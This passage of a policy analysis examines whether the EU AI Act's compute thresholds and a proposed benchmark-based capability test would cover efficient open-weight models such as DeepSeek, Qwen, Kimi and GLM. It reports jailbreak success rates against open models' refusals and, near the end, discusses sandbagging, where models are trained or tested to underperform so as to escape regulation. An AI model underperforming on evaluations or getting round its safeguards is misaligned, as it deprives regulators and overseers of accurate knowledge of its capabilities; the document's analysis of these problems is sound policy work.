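The developer of a closed model can use safeguards on its own servers to block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. The public gets the versions with safeguards on, so the lags in cyber compare open models with versions of closed models that very few people can use.

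Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without any of these outer protections. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which has proved patchy. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did better and refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks in the joint British and American tests.

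Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their protections on. Even good refusal training gives limited security in an open model, because anyone with the weights can train it away. The House committees estimate that doing so costs a few thousand dollars.

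An attacker who is not among the few people with access to unrestricted closed models may therefore get more practical help from an open model that is six months behind than from the leading closed model. Nobody has measured this directly. Measuring it would require a test in which people with the same skills attempted the same tasks with an open model and with a closed model that has safeguards.

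### Biological and chemical misuse

There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did with their safeguards on, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the result shows weak safeguards but not whether the model could help anyone cause harm.

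General science tests offer an indirect hint of open models' abilities in chemistry and biology. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, Mythos Preview 83% and GPT-5.5 79%, a far smaller gap than in cyber. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work. If open models trail the leaders in these fields by four to eight months, as they do elsewhere, some have reached that level or soon will. But this is an inference from general ability, as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes no test of chemical misuse and UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only cyber.

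### Relative and absolute capability

UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the strongest closed models. They also concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it were given initial access and told to do so, though real targets would be harder than their simulated network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Article 3(64) of the AI Act uses a relative measure, how far a model is from the leaders. But the danger to a weakly defended company depends on what K3 can do, whether or not better models exist.

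An open model can fall further behind the frontier without becoming less capable. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, every open model fell further behind in cyber, but none became less able to attack a network. Copies of an open model also stay in circulation after its developer replaces it, so its capabilities remain available even as the frontier advances.

The lag still matters for safety because it gives defenders time, although it doesn't make the open model harmless once it is released. UK AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

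On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 136 and 141, and each was trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP. No model released before the Act entered into force in August 2024 scored above about 132. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2023 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 126. Each of the four open-weight models was still behind the best closed model of its time.

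## Do compute thresholds miss efficient models as a rule?

DeepSeek-R1 scores 13 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 and not R1. Any threshold low enough to cover R1 would also cover GPT-4, so moving the threshold can't single out the higher-scoring model.

Critics of compute thresholds expect more such cases because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute. If the threshold stays fixed, the best model that someone can train just below it improves every year. But the leading models, which set the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities, also improve every year, so a model just below the threshold can get better and still fall further behind. Whether the threshold misses efficient models as a rule depends on how quickly compute requirements fall and who benefits most from the decline.

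### How fast compute requirements fall

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study from Epoch AI, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year. Their range for the halving time, five to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly factor of between 1.8 and 5.3.

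If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP one year takes about 3.3 × 10^24 the next and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. The EU's legislators reached agreement on the Act in December 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 came out twelve months later, after 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. The exact match is a coincidence, but the estimate does predict a drop of that size within a year.

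Comparing V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check on the pace. V3 came out 21 months later, used about a sixth of the compute and scored seven points higher. If the two had scored the same, the efficiency gain would be 2.8-fold a year, so the true figure for this pair is higher. But this is only one pair, and V3 was unusually efficient for its time.

Newer figures fall in the same range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and Moonshot puts the gain from Kimi K2 to K3 at about 2.5 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the historical gain to changes that save more compute in larger training runs, chiefly the move to the transformer. Small models gained much less. If that still holds, the average rate overstates the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of compute,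 and the developers with the largest runs gain the most.

### Who benefits from efficiency

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of greater compute efficiency. More developers can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model from the compute it already has (the performance effect). Because the richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, they tend to reach new capabilities first, and others follow as the cost falls.

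The richest developers have also been increasing their training compute faster than efficiency has improved. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and Epoch AI uses 4.6-fold in its central projection. At that rate, with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, each year's largest training run has about 14 times the effective compute of the previous year's. A developer that stays at 10^25 FLOP gets only the threefold gain.

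If efficient methods helped everyone equally, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be between ten and eleven months behind, because 14-fold annual growth takes that long to cover a factor of ten. But R1 was only about one month behind o1, on perhaps a tenth of the compute. Kimi K2 used about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP, a level that xAI's Grok-3 had passed five months earlier. If the leading model of July 2025 used at least that much, K2 should have been well over a year behind, but its measured lag was under seven months.

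So the open developers did better than they would have if efficiency gains were shared equally. Epoch AI considers three possible reasons. The open developers might invent better methods faster, but that seems unlikely, since testing new methods takes a lot of compute and the leading companies can pay more for researchers. They might copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs just as easily, especially when the models are open. Or they might distil the leaders' models, which does favour developers with less compute.

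Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for narrow skills. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs solved 92.8% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that across a wide range of tasks distillation can make up for a severalfold gap in compute, but not a tenfold one.

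R1 also benefited from timing. Reasoning training improved efficiency much more than most innovations, and DeepSeek worked it out within months of OpenAI. A smaller developer can't count on a jump like that every year. Distillation is more dependable, but it requires access to the leading models, and their developers can withhold the best ones.

### What the threshold has missed so far

Three Chinese developers released near-frontier models below 10^25 FLOP and later a much larger flagship.

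| Developer | Near-frontier models below the threshold | Larger successor | Where the successor stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | At the threshold, more likely above |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025) | Qwen3.8 (2026) | Very probably above |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Probably above |

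DeepSeek's first missed model was followed 16 months later by a successor at the threshold. Its pre-training compute grew 2.9-fold in that time, or about 2.2-fold a year. That was roughly half the leaders' growth rate, but enough to reach the fixed threshold.

The threshold missed a series of models that were each near the frontier for a few months, rather than one model that stayed there for 16. R1 was three points behind the best closed model in January 2025 and 7.5 points behind by the end of April, after OpenAI released o3. By then Alibaba had released Qwen3, and K2 followed in July.

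"As a rule" is too strong for flagships. The threshold missed about one generation of them, and their developers' later flagships exceeded it. The claim fits the much smaller Flash models better. They aren't near the frontier, so the Act's relative definition probably doesn't cover them. But each new generation is more capable than the last, and a fixed threshold will keep missing them as long as developers want models that are cheap to run.

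### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it as a first filter because a regulator that wants to act early needs a measure available before the model exists, which rules out capability tests and user counts. In their view, the threshold should give regulators visibility and make companies study the risks of their largest models. Any further precautions should depend mostly on the results, and it should be possible to lift those that turn out to be unnecessary.

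Heim and Koessler also consider a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Better methods weaken the link between compute and risk, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, so that regulators can adjust. Erben and colleagues are less confident and write that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. R1 supports their view. It came out when the threshold was already in the Act and less than four months before the EU's code of practice for these models was due.

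The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because later tests can release them, but it is weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss models, because a model that never enters the process is not due for any later test. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they rely partly on other rules to deal with those.

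When the EU's threshold misses a model, the authorities also learn less about it after release, because only providers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act also doesn't require other model providers to exchange information about such incidents with the companies that build on their models. If an application built on Kimi K2 caused serious harm, Moonshot might not have to tell the authorities or the application's developer what it knew.

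### Objections to compute as a measure

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also argues that thresholds ignore what happens after training, when users can get better results from a model by giving it more computation per question.

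In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has shown a hundredfold reduction in training compute across a broad range of tasks. The possibility matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because whoever downloads the model decides how much computation to use for each answer, and the developer can't cap it.

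Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the role thresholds can and should play, and describes existing laws inaccurately. Their criticism is fair to the extent that she treats a threshold as a complete measure of risk, but it doesn't refute the evidence that capable models fall below the threshold. Ansari considers training thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient as a system of regulation.

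Meyers and colleagues raise a different objection, based on technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a product does without favouring one technical way of building it. They argue that the Act's rules for AI systems follow this principle but its compute thresholds depart from it. They ask whether high training compute is a sufficient sign of risk, or even a necessary one, now that developers can use fine-tuning and distillation to make smaller models capable.

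A compute threshold can miss mixture-of-experts models because they take less compute to train than equally good dense models. A rough estimate from controlled experiments is that a dense model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would have needed around 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have had to notify the Commission, while DeepSeek would not, although users would get much the same capability from either model. The Act thus gives developers a small extra reason to choose a mixture-of-experts design, which most would choose anyway because it is cheaper.

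Meyers and colleagues recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of both compute thresholds, but they don't name a replacement in the recommendation itself. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies supported the project, and the centre says they are not responsible for the paper's contents. A neutral rule wouldn't necessarily suit companies with large models, since it could just as easily cover more models as fewer.

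### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

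They accept that efficiency, taken alone, is a reason to lower the threshold, but they object that lowering it would bring in many older and weaker models before it reliably caught the efficient ones. They would therefore lower it only as a last resort, use other tools as capabilities spread to smaller training runs, and have the Commission designate the exceptions.

The dispute is about what the threshold is for. A threshold that rises with the leading models helps a regulator see what is coming, but applying safeguards to every model with a certain dangerous capability would require a threshold that falls. Erben and colleagues present this choice to policymakers, but the 10^26 FLOP threshold they recommend only suits tracking the leading models.

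Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, just as open-weight models have started to reach the current threshold. If DeepSeek's compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, its flagship would not reach 10^26 until early 2029.

The regulator's limited capacity is one argument for raising the threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan reported, about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. But a provider above the threshold has to notify the Commission and evaluate its own model, whereas the Commission has to build the case itself for designating a model below it. A higher threshold would therefore save the unit some work on older models but give it more work on efficient new ones.

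A 10^26 threshold would not stay selective for long either. Epoch AI's central projection is about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. By 2030 the central projection is 235 models, compared with 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

Erben and colleagues write that compute thresholds would become useless at any level if developers kept the same base models and improved them through post-training that uses little compute, because capabilities would rise while total compute barely increased. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Z.ai has since attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

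Z.ai may have used a lot of compute on that post-training, which would have raised the total too, but it needn't have. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and in 2024 it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. GLM-5.3 is close to the case that Erben and colleagues described, though one model doesn't establish a trend.

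### What the Commission has done under Article 51(3)

In January 2025, France wanted a new threshold in place by 2 August, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, adds that experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision combined with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep this separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

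The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. These priorities would fit a regulator more worried about catching too many models than about missing efficient ones, although the note did not specify whether "low priority" meant that no work would happen that year.

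Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments. Article 51 still set it at 10^25 FLOP in July, and it seems that no delegated act had been adopted or formally proposed by early December. Because of the three-month objection period, even an act adopted now would normally not apply before March 2027.

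If the Commission changes the threshold, it will probably raise it. In its questions and answers, the Commission describes the aim of any update as continuing to single out the most advanced models, and the governments known to have lobbied for a change want fewer models covered. Article 51(3) would also allow the Commission to lower the threshold.

### A threshold that moves

The Commission could set the threshold by formula instead of revising it repeatedly. The next table shows two such formulas, both starting at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. One divides the threshold by three each year to follow a fixed level of capability. The other multiplies it by 4.6 each year to keep pace with the largest training runs.

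| December | Following a fixed capability | Following the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^26 |

The falling threshold would now cover every model in the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi lines discussed here, including V4-Flash. By early 2028 it would reach 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's guide figure for what counts as a general-purpose model. The systemic-risk class, which was meant to be a small part of the general-purpose class, would then include all of it. The rising threshold, at 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP, would cover none of the models discussed here. Even on the highest estimate of its pre-training compute, Kimi K3 used about a fortieth of that amount.

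Erben and colleagues discuss a version of the rising threshold, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would keep the number of models manageable, since Epoch AI's central projection has only 11 new notable models above that level in 2030. But developers couldn't be sure in advance which rules would apply to them, and the leading companies could shift the threshold by choosing what to disclose about their own runs. Erben and colleagues also warn that this threshold may not capture efficiency gains. In the main text of their study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, but their summary recommends reviews twice a year.

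They also mention that a lower threshold might need to apply only to models developed after a certain date, which they consider an unwelcome complication. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models released since the start of 2025 would catch R1, Qwen3 and, with its post-training, Kimi K2. It would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, which is less capable than R1, unless the old threshold still applied to them. It would also miss V3, which was released a few days too early, and the date and the compute figure would need updating every year or so.

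### California and New York

California and New York combine compute with a measure of the developer's size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the heaviest, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million.

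A test of developer size protects small companies and universities from rules written for the largest developers. It doesn't help catch efficient models, because it applies in addition to the compute threshold and can only reduce the number of developers covered. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, but Qwen3.8's training compute is far below 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. A cost test would have missed DeepSeek-V3 by an even wider margin, since DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for its full training cost about $5.6 million.

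New York's June 2025 text had one provision aimed at efficient models, which extended coverage to models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute had cost more than $5 million. To apply it to a Chinese open-weight model, the state would have had to prove the distillation, which the model's developer would have strong reasons to hide.

Neither state's threshold changes automatically. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

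## Would a capability test catch them?

The result of a capability test would not depend on how efficiently a developer trained the model. Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act allows for such a test by mentioning benchmarks, but the Commission has not adopted any. The most concrete proposal is Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It is an external study in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' work on compute thresholds. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection to inform policy, although none of it represents the Commission's position.

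In the study's worked example, DeepSeek-V3 passes the test and Llama 3.1 405B fails it, even though Llama was trained with more than ten times as much compute. V3's pass depends on which model sets the passing threshold, and Llama's failure depends partly on how the testers ran one benchmark.

### From a table of scores to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues start with 33 models' scores on four benchmarks. They combine each model's four scores into one using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together.

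On a graph of models' mathematics scores against their science scores, the points form a long, thin cloud, because models that are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the models differ most. A model's position on that line is its overall score. With four benchmarks, the cloud has four dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

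To score a new model, a tester would do the following:

1. Take the model's result on each benchmark and subtract the average of the 33 models.
2. Divide by a number that reflects how widely the 33 models' results vary on that benchmark.
3. Multiply each result by a weight that describes the direction of the line, and add up the four products.

The averages, spreads and weights are fixed once the table exists, so the three steps collapse into a single formula:

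score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

P, G, M and H are the model's results on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, as fractions from 0 to 1. A model that is average for this group scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it are closer together, so each percentage point means more. After the adjustment in step 2, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each.

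The line accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The rest comes from models that are unusually strong on some benchmarks and weak on others, which a single score doesn't show.

### The benchmarks and the order of testing

MMLU-Pro is a large set of ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems in a widely used mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest two benchmarks for models acting as agents, but leave them out of the worked example. One is a sample of 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and the other is a reduced version of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering.

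Hobbhahn and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers already use, that measure general skills and that anyone can download. As a rough guide, a run should cost no more than $1,000, and one skilled person should need no more than three days to set up and run the benchmark. The benchmark must also leave room for improvement. They count it as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

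They propose testing in stages, with illustrative cut-offs, so that weak models don't need the full set of tests. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not tested further. The next stage has cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only models that pass this stage take the remaining tests and receive an overall score.

The wording of the middle stage doesn't make clear whether a model must fail one benchmark or both to be eliminated. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, would be eliminated if failing one is enough, but would otherwise reach the final stage by 0.2 points.

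### DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o

DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, 55.1% on GPQA-diamond, 66.2% on MATH-level-5 and 88.4% on HumanEval. The formula gives

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81.

The study reports 1.83, because it uses unrounded weights.

The formula only ranks models, so the regulator has to choose a reference model to determine which ones have high-impact capabilities. Every model that scores at least as high as the reference counts as having them. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example. Nine of the 33 models reach that score, including GPT-4o itself, and DeepSeek-V3 ranks fifth.

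The next table combines the study's scores with training compute. The figures for closed models come from Epoch AI's list of large training runs.

| | Reaches the GPT-4o bar (0.99) | Falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 10^25 FLOP** | DeepSeek-V3 (1.83), Qwen2.5 72B (1.11), probably o3-mini (3.11) and o1-mini (2.53) | Llama 3.1 70B (−0.02), Gemma 2 27B (−0.45) |
| **Above 10^25 FLOP** | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2.10), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.78), GPT-4o (0.99) | Llama 3.1 405B (0.52), Claude 3 Opus (0.49) |

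A compute threshold and a capability test give the same result for models in the top right and bottom left cells, and different results for models in the other two. The compute presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5 72B, both of which score higher.

The agreement in the bottom left cell is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI estimated the compute of all three models there from their benchmark scores, so the high scores partly explain the high compute estimates. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B are better evidence because their developers published the numbers needed to calculate training compute directly.

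OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, has the highest score of all 33 models, yet Epoch AI considers it likely to be below 10^25 FLOP because of its size. A capability test would therefore cover small closed models from American companies as well as Chinese open-weight ones.

### A more realistic bar

GPT-4o was nine months old by the worked example's date of February 2025, and eight models in the table beat it. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and write that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79. With that score as the bar, DeepSeek-V3 would fail by almost a point, and only o3-mini and o1-preview would pass.

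So V3 could have entered the class in February 2025 and left it by July without changing. This is because the Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, which is also why the study recommends revising the bar every six months. A model's total training compute, by contrast, never falls.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B came out around the time of the stricter bar and would have been borderline cases. On GPQA-diamond, one of the four benchmarks, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard gives these results:

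| Model | GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning | 75.0% |
| o1 | 73.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 69.4% |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 both score above Claude Sonnet 4 in one of its modes and below it in the other. A regulator that chose Claude Sonnet 4 as its reference would have to specify the mode, and on this benchmark that choice would decide whether the two open models passed. The differences are also small. The benchmark has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions, and Kimi K2 trails o1 by about four.

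### How errors change the result

To test how stable their ranking was, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the scores, removed benchmarks and removed models, then compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap places, so 1 means an identical ranking. Typical noise of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and removing any one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93. When they removed 30 of the 33 models at random and recalculated the weights, tau averaged 0.81. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes but describe the analysis as preliminary.

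A legal test can still work if parts of the ranking are wrong, as long as the models near the bar fall on the correct side. By the formula, independent noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark moves a model's overall score by about 0.13. Qwen2.5 72B cleared the GPT-4o bar by only 0.11, so noise of that size could easily change its result. DeepSeek-V3 cleared the bar by 0.83, so the same noise would almost never change its result.

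Differences in how testers run a benchmark can change scores by much more than random noise does. The study lists Llama 3.1 405B at 35.9% on GPQA-diamond, whereas Epoch AI measured 51%. Using Epoch AI's figure raises Llama's overall score from 0.52 to 1.02, just above the published bar. But Epoch AI also measured GPT-4o at 49% instead of 43.9%, which would raise the bar to 1.16. Llama would then fall short again, by 0.14 instead of the original 0.47. The two sets of measurements agree closely on MATH-level-5, so the discrepancy seems specific to GPQA-diamond. If providers test their own models, as the study envisages, they would have to run the benchmarks exactly as the regulator ran them on the reference model.

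DeepSeek-R1 had the worst problem, scoring −2.66, third from the bottom and below Google's small Gemma 2 9B, even though DeepSeek had built it on V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain in a note that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. They recorded 7.1% for it on GPQA-diamond, while DeepSeek reported 71.5%. METR, which tests how well models work autonomously, put R1 slightly ahead of o1-preview on its general tasks in *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025).

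The study acknowledges this failure and presents the table only as a demonstration. Still, R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is below the 65% cut-off, so the staged procedure would have dismissed one of the strongest open-weight models of its time after the first test. At least one other entry looks wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on MATH-level-5, ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated some missing results statistically, and this may be one of them.

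By setting a token limit, testers also decide what counts as the model's capability. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving it more computation per answer. A test of the finished model would pick up any gains from the first three, but gains from the fourth only if testers allowed the model enough computation.

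### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

The four benchmarks in the formula are now nearly useless for comparing leading models. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought HumanEval might be saturated and MMLU-Pro soon would be. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page shows three top results between 89.5% and 89.8%. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA-diamond on new models. Its final leaderboard, from September 2026, has Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.5%, with Qwen3.8 Max at 93.7%, Kimi K3 at 92.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 92.4%.

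K3 is five questions behind the leader on that test. But V4-Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's unpublished software test. A regulator that relied on GPQA-diamond would conclude that V4-Pro practically matches the frontier. Keeping o1 as the reference model would be no better, since 87 entries on the leaderboard now rank above it, including a Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters.

GPQA-diamond isn't saturated under the study's rule, which requires the three best models to be within one point of 100%. They are about five points below it. The regulator could lower the assumed ceiling to allow for faulty questions, but it would have to work out by how much.

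Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a more practical definition, under which a benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Their index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and they call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. For GPQA-diamond in September 2026, with a gap of 1.5 points, their default settings give about 0.97. Those settings are strict, because they treat a test of 198 questions as if it had only 14. If all 198 count in full, the index is about 0.64, which is still moderate saturation.

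Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 43% of those less than two years old. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, and those written by experts took longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones.

A separate problem is contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the training data and a model can score well by remembering them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for no longer reporting results on this benchmark, one of the six that Hobbhahn and colleagues had suggested. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some problems. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions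 of 59%.

Contamination and saturation would tend to make a legal test include too many models. A contaminated score makes a weak model look strong, and a saturated benchmark makes a model six months behind look equal to the leader. An open-weight developer that tuned its model to public benchmarks could face duties that the model's real abilities don't justify.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose hidden test questions to deal with contamination. These should help against memorised answers, and CAISI's unpublished test did separate models that looked similar on a public one. But hidden questions may not make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only eight of their 60 were private. Hidden questions also make it harder for providers to test their own models, and self-testing was a main attraction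 of the proposal.

To deal with saturation, the study proposes reviewing the benchmarks, the bar and the testing instructions every six months, with help from a group of experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate within months, so a slower schedule would hardly work. But if every change needed a delegated act, the legal process could take so long that a new set of benchmarks would be due for replacement by the time the objection period ended.

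The formula also stops working if any of these four benchmarks is replaced, because its weights apply only to them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is better suited to replacements because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's capability, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes.

### Scoring badly on purpose

Developers normally want high scores, but if a high score brought legal duties, some would have a reason to aim lower, known as sandbagging. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between training a model to do worse on the chosen benchmarks and testing a capable model in a way that doesn't show its full ability.

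The study argues that deliberately scoring low would hurt a provider's sales, because customers look at these benchmarks. Providers would not be allowed to train on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose those that did. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, the study specifies the prompting method, the randomness setting and the number of runs, which leaves little freedom to test badly. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

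The argument from reputation is the weakest, because a company can submit a poor result on an old benchmark and advertise a good one on a newer test. Precise instructions help more, but the study acknowledges that they are harder to write for agent benchmarks, where results depend on the tools and software around the model. R1's missing answers also show that a very low score can be an honest mistake, so intent would be hard to prove.

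Open weights make this kind of cheating easier to detect because the regulator can download the model that everyone else uses and repeat the test on its own machines. But the rule on better results covers only the provider's stated methods. If a developer superficially trained away a skill, users might restore it with a little fine-tuning, and the official test would not measure the restored version.

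### Adding safety benchmarks

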